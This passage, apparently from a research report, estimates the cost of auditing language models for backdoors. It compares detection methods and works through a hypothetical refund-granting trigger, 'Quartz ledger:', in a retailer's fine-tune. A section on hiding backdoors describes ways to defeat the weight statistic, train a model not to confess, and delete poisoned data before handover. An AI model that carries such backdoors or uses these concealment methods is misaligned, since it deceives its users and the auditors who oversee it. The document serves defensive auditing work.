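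Khilar's weight-difference statistic takes far less compute. It needs less than 15 minutes of base-model runs on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect model built on that base. The auditor also needs at least five clean fine-tunes and a separate reference model, all of which are reusable too.

WARP's trained version needs many more models than the simple version. Huang and colleagues trained each estimator on 32 fine-tuned models and tried five learning rates for each model, for a total of 160 training runs. They suggest shorter runs would be enough. The models were tiny by current standards, but each used 5,000 examples from the developer's source. An auditor would therefore need far more of that text than the 2,500 labelled examples the simple version requires.

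| Method | Computing time | Extra models or texts | Skilled labour (estimated) | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 8–352 GPU-hours for one dictionary on a small model | 100 million tokens or more | Days to weeks | GPT-4o |
| Crosscoder | About 96 GPU-hours | A second model and 100 million paired tokens | Weeks | 20 billion weights |
| Weight-difference statistic | Under 15 minutes, plus clean fine-tunes | Base model and six clean fine-tunes | Two days | 0.5 billion weights |
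| Trigger scanner | 510 continuations, plus scoring | None | One day | 14 billion weights |
| WARP, trained version | 160 fine-tuning runs | Base model and many examples from the same source | A week | GPT-2 small |
| Language model as auditor | 25,000 tokens written per audit | None for chat alone | Hours, to check ten guesses | 70 billion weights |
| Exact search of the data | Under a second per query (estimated) | The data and an index | Hours | Does not depend on the model |
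| Attribution to examples | About one pass of training (estimated) | The data and the weights | Days | 52 billion weights |

The scanner takes little compute because it first extracts a short list of likely strings from the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with a method whose running time grows with vocabulary size. That method did not finish within 24 hours on a model with only 270 million weights.

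### What it costs to use the data

A computer can search trillions of tokens quickly if someone has prepared an index. One kind lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. To find a phrase, the computer repeatedly halves the part of the list left to search, which takes about 44 steps for 15 trillion tokens. The list needs about 5.5 bytes per token and the text about three more, so together they would take up roughly 130 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost $2,600 a month. Building the index would cost more, but the developer would have to do it only once.

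A semantic index costs more because a model has to process the whole corpus. A small embedding model with 100 million weights would need an estimated 2,000 GPU-hours, or $6,000, and larger models would cost proportionally more.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) applied attribution to models with up to 52 billion weights. The compute required also depends on how much text the auditor scores, so attribution is practical for fine-tuning data but very expensive for pretraining data. Computing a gradient takes about six operations per weight per token, the same as a training step. For a model with 8 billion weights, the bank's 8 million tokens would take about 16 minutes on one GPU. Fifteen trillion tokens would take 500,000 GPU-hours, or $1.5 million, not counting the Hessian approximation. An auditor would therefore use search to narrow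 the corpus first.

The legal and security work may well cost more than the searching. Companies and evaluators rarely publish what they spend on it. If one lawyer for each side needs two weeks to agree terms, and an engineer needs two weeks to set up a secure machine on the developer's premises, that is 240 hours of skilled work before the auditor reads anything. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, but it hardly depends on how many searches the auditor runs, and a second audit of the same company should cost less.

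An auditor who works from the weights of an openly released model avoids this expense. With a closed model, working from the weights may save nothing, because anyone who copies the weights has the product, so the developer will guard them at least as carefully as the data.

### One example in a thousand

Suppose a retailer fine-tunes an open model with 8 billion weights on 100,000 customer conversations of 400 tokens each. In 100 of these conversations, the customer's message begins "Quartz ledger:" and the assistant grants a refund it should have refused.

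An auditor who reads the conversations in random order will reach the first poisoned one after 990 on average, or 33 hours. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the auditor has to read about 3,000, which takes 100 hours. The auditor may not become suspicious until the odd opening phrase appears a second time, and a 95% chance of seeing it twice requires reading about 4,700 conversations, or 158 hours. Software that lists unusual phrases by frequency could find this one in minutes, since it appears 100 times, but would be much less useful for a trigger that customers express in many different ways.

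A vague suspicion saves nearly all of the reading if it points to the right topic. Suppose the auditor has heard that the assistant is too generous with refunds, and a search finds 2,000 conversations about refunds, including all 100 poisoned ones. One in 20 of these conversations is poisoned, so the auditor can read 58 of them in about two hours and have a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. If the auditor had heard a rumour about delivery times instead, the search would have been useless.

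With the weights and the base model, the auditor could try Khilar's statistic. This model has about 22 times as many weights as the smallest one Khilar tested, and perhaps 2.6 times the vocabulary. If GPU time rises in proportion, the base-model runs would take about 14 GPU-hours. Six clean fine-tunes on 10,000 conversations each would add two or three hours. The computing would cost about $50, and the auditor might need two days to set it up and test the results.

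Nobody knows how likely this is to work. The trigger appeared in one in eight of the training examples for Khilar's models, 125 times the rate in the retailer's data. The absolute numbers are closer, because Khilar's training sets were small and contained only about 256 examples with the trigger, compared with the retailer's 100. But the retailer's other 99,900 conversations also change the weights, and could hide the effect of those 100.

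Without a base model, the auditor could use the trigger scanner. If the model's continuations reflected its training data, 510 of them would have a 40% chance of including the phrase at least once (1 − 0.999^510). One appearance would not help, because the scanner looks for strings that recur. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, half of the training examples contained the trigger, and it appeared on average in 42–95% of continuations, depending on the model and task. On the same assumption that continuations reflect the training data, the auditor could expect about ten appearances in 10,000 continuations, which would take an estimated less than one GPU-hour to draw. But models don't always repeat their data in proportion, and the backdoored model Haselhorst and colleagues sampled produced far fewer related continuations than its training data would suggest.

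| Route | Auditor's time | Computing | Chance of finding the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data at random | 100 hours | None | 95%, if one sighting is enough |
| Searching data with a suspicion | 2 hours | Negligible | 95%, if the suspicion is right |
| Weights and base model | 16 hours | About 17 GPU-hours | Unknown |
| Weights alone | 8 hours | About 1 GPU-hour | Unknown, probably low |

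All of these figures are estimates, and the first two rows leave out the 240 hours of work to arrange access.

Even a method that usually fails can be worth trying first. If it takes c hours and succeeds with probability p, and the auditor otherwise falls back on a route that takes d hours, the expected time is

c + (1 − p)d

Trying the weights first saves time on average when p, the chance that the method succeeds, is greater than c/d, where c is the time spent on the weights and d is the time needed to use the data instead. Arranging access to the data and then reading it at random takes 340 hours, so spending 16 hours on the weights first is worthwhile if the method succeeds more than about 5% of the time. If the auditor already has the data and a good suspicion about what to look for, d is two hours and the weights method can't save time. The calculation assumes that the auditor can get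 the data eventually and recognises when the weights method has failed.

### What a few labelled examples are worth

The auditor's problem is much easier with a few conversations already labelled as showing the bad behaviour. Kaneko's theorem shows that, in general, an auditor with enough labelled triggers can learn the trigger condition as well as the attacker's model did. If the auditor can also assume the trigger is a phrase, very few examples may be enough.

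Suppose there are H candidate phrases and an innocent one appears in a fraction q of conversations. The chance that it appears in all m marked conversations by coincidence is q^m, so the expected number of coincidences is Hq^m. To keep this below a small number δ, the auditor needs

m ≥ ln(H/δ) / ln(1/q)

With a million candidates, q = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, m is 4, so four marked conversations would usually be enough to pick out "Quartz ledger:". Real phrases don't occur independently, and words such as "refund" would appear in all four, but a few ordinary refund conversations would rule those out. A more complicated condition, such as a statistical pattern of words, could take thousands of examples.

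How the developer chooses the sample matters more than its size. A random 1,000 of the retailer's conversations would contain one trigger on average, and often none. Four customer complaints about strange refunds, with the original messages attached, would be far more useful. A random sample still shows the auditor what the conversations look like, so that the clean fine-tunes can resemble the real one, and it can supply the labelled examples for WARP's simple version.

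The two kinds of access can also make each other easier. If the weight difference points to " ledger", the auditor can ask the retailer to search for that word and supply every conversation that contains it. This needs a much narrower agreement than full access to the data, but it relies on the retailer to run the search honestly.

### When the developer has something to hide

Hiding a backdoor from an auditor can have almost no downside for a developer. Khilar tested an attack that leaves the first 13 layers untrained, then adds random changes of a normal size to them. The statistic did not detect the trigger in any of the eight models, and every backdoor still worked at full strength. A second attack adds a term to the training loss that penalises the quantity the auditor measures. It requires only the base model, and it defeated the method at every strength tested without reducing the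 backdoor's success or the model's ordinary accuracy.

An auditor could respond by testing the top token from each of the ten places Khilar measured, which is not much extra work. In the eight models with the penalty, the trigger still ranked first at one of those places, although not overall. But Khilar has not measured how many false leads these extra tests would produce on clean models, and the attacker could change tactics again.

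Training a model not to confess also increases the work an audit takes. Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor always wrote 25,000 tokens per attempt. It succeeded on average 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest, which is about 49,000 and 113,000 tokens per success. A real auditor would also have to work out which attempts had succeeded.

Hiding something from a data audit is even easier if nobody checks that the files are complete, because the retailer could delete the 100 conversations before handing over the rest. To check, the auditor could fine-tune the base model on the supplied data, which would take an estimated four GPU-hours for three passes. This would produce an unusually good clean model for comparison, since it would differ from the suspect mainly in the missing conversations and the random choices made in training. For a pretraining corpus,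 the same check would take about 500,000 GPU-hours.

### Who pays for a false alarm

An auditor who screens many models may spend most of the follow-up time on clean ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have backdoors, and a scanner detects 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It would flag about nine backdoored models and 50 clean ones. If each follow-up takes two eight-hour days, the clean models would take up 800 hours. The 5% false-positive rate is an assumption, and the true rate could be higher. Even a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance (0.8^13) of flagging none of the 13 clean models in Bullwinkel and colleagues' test.

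If the auditor can't settle the matter from the weights, the developer also has more work to do. How much depends on how specific the finding is. When a method identifies a particular word, the developer can search the training data for it and show the auditor the results within a day. When a classifier only labels a model as poisoned, the developer has no particular example to explain and may have to open the whole dataset to inspection to rebut the label. A large company can afford the lawyers for that, but a volunteer who has published a fine-tuned model probably can't, and may have to withdraw it.

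Users are worse off if a company withdraws or restricts a harmless model. If the company suspects a trigger phrase, it can disrupt users less by deleting the suspicious token from every message before it reaches the model. In Khilar's tests on six backdoors, this reduced the average success rate from 100% to 5% without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. If the alarm was false, most of the retailer's customers would never notice that the word "ledger" was being removed from their messages, though those with accounting questions might.
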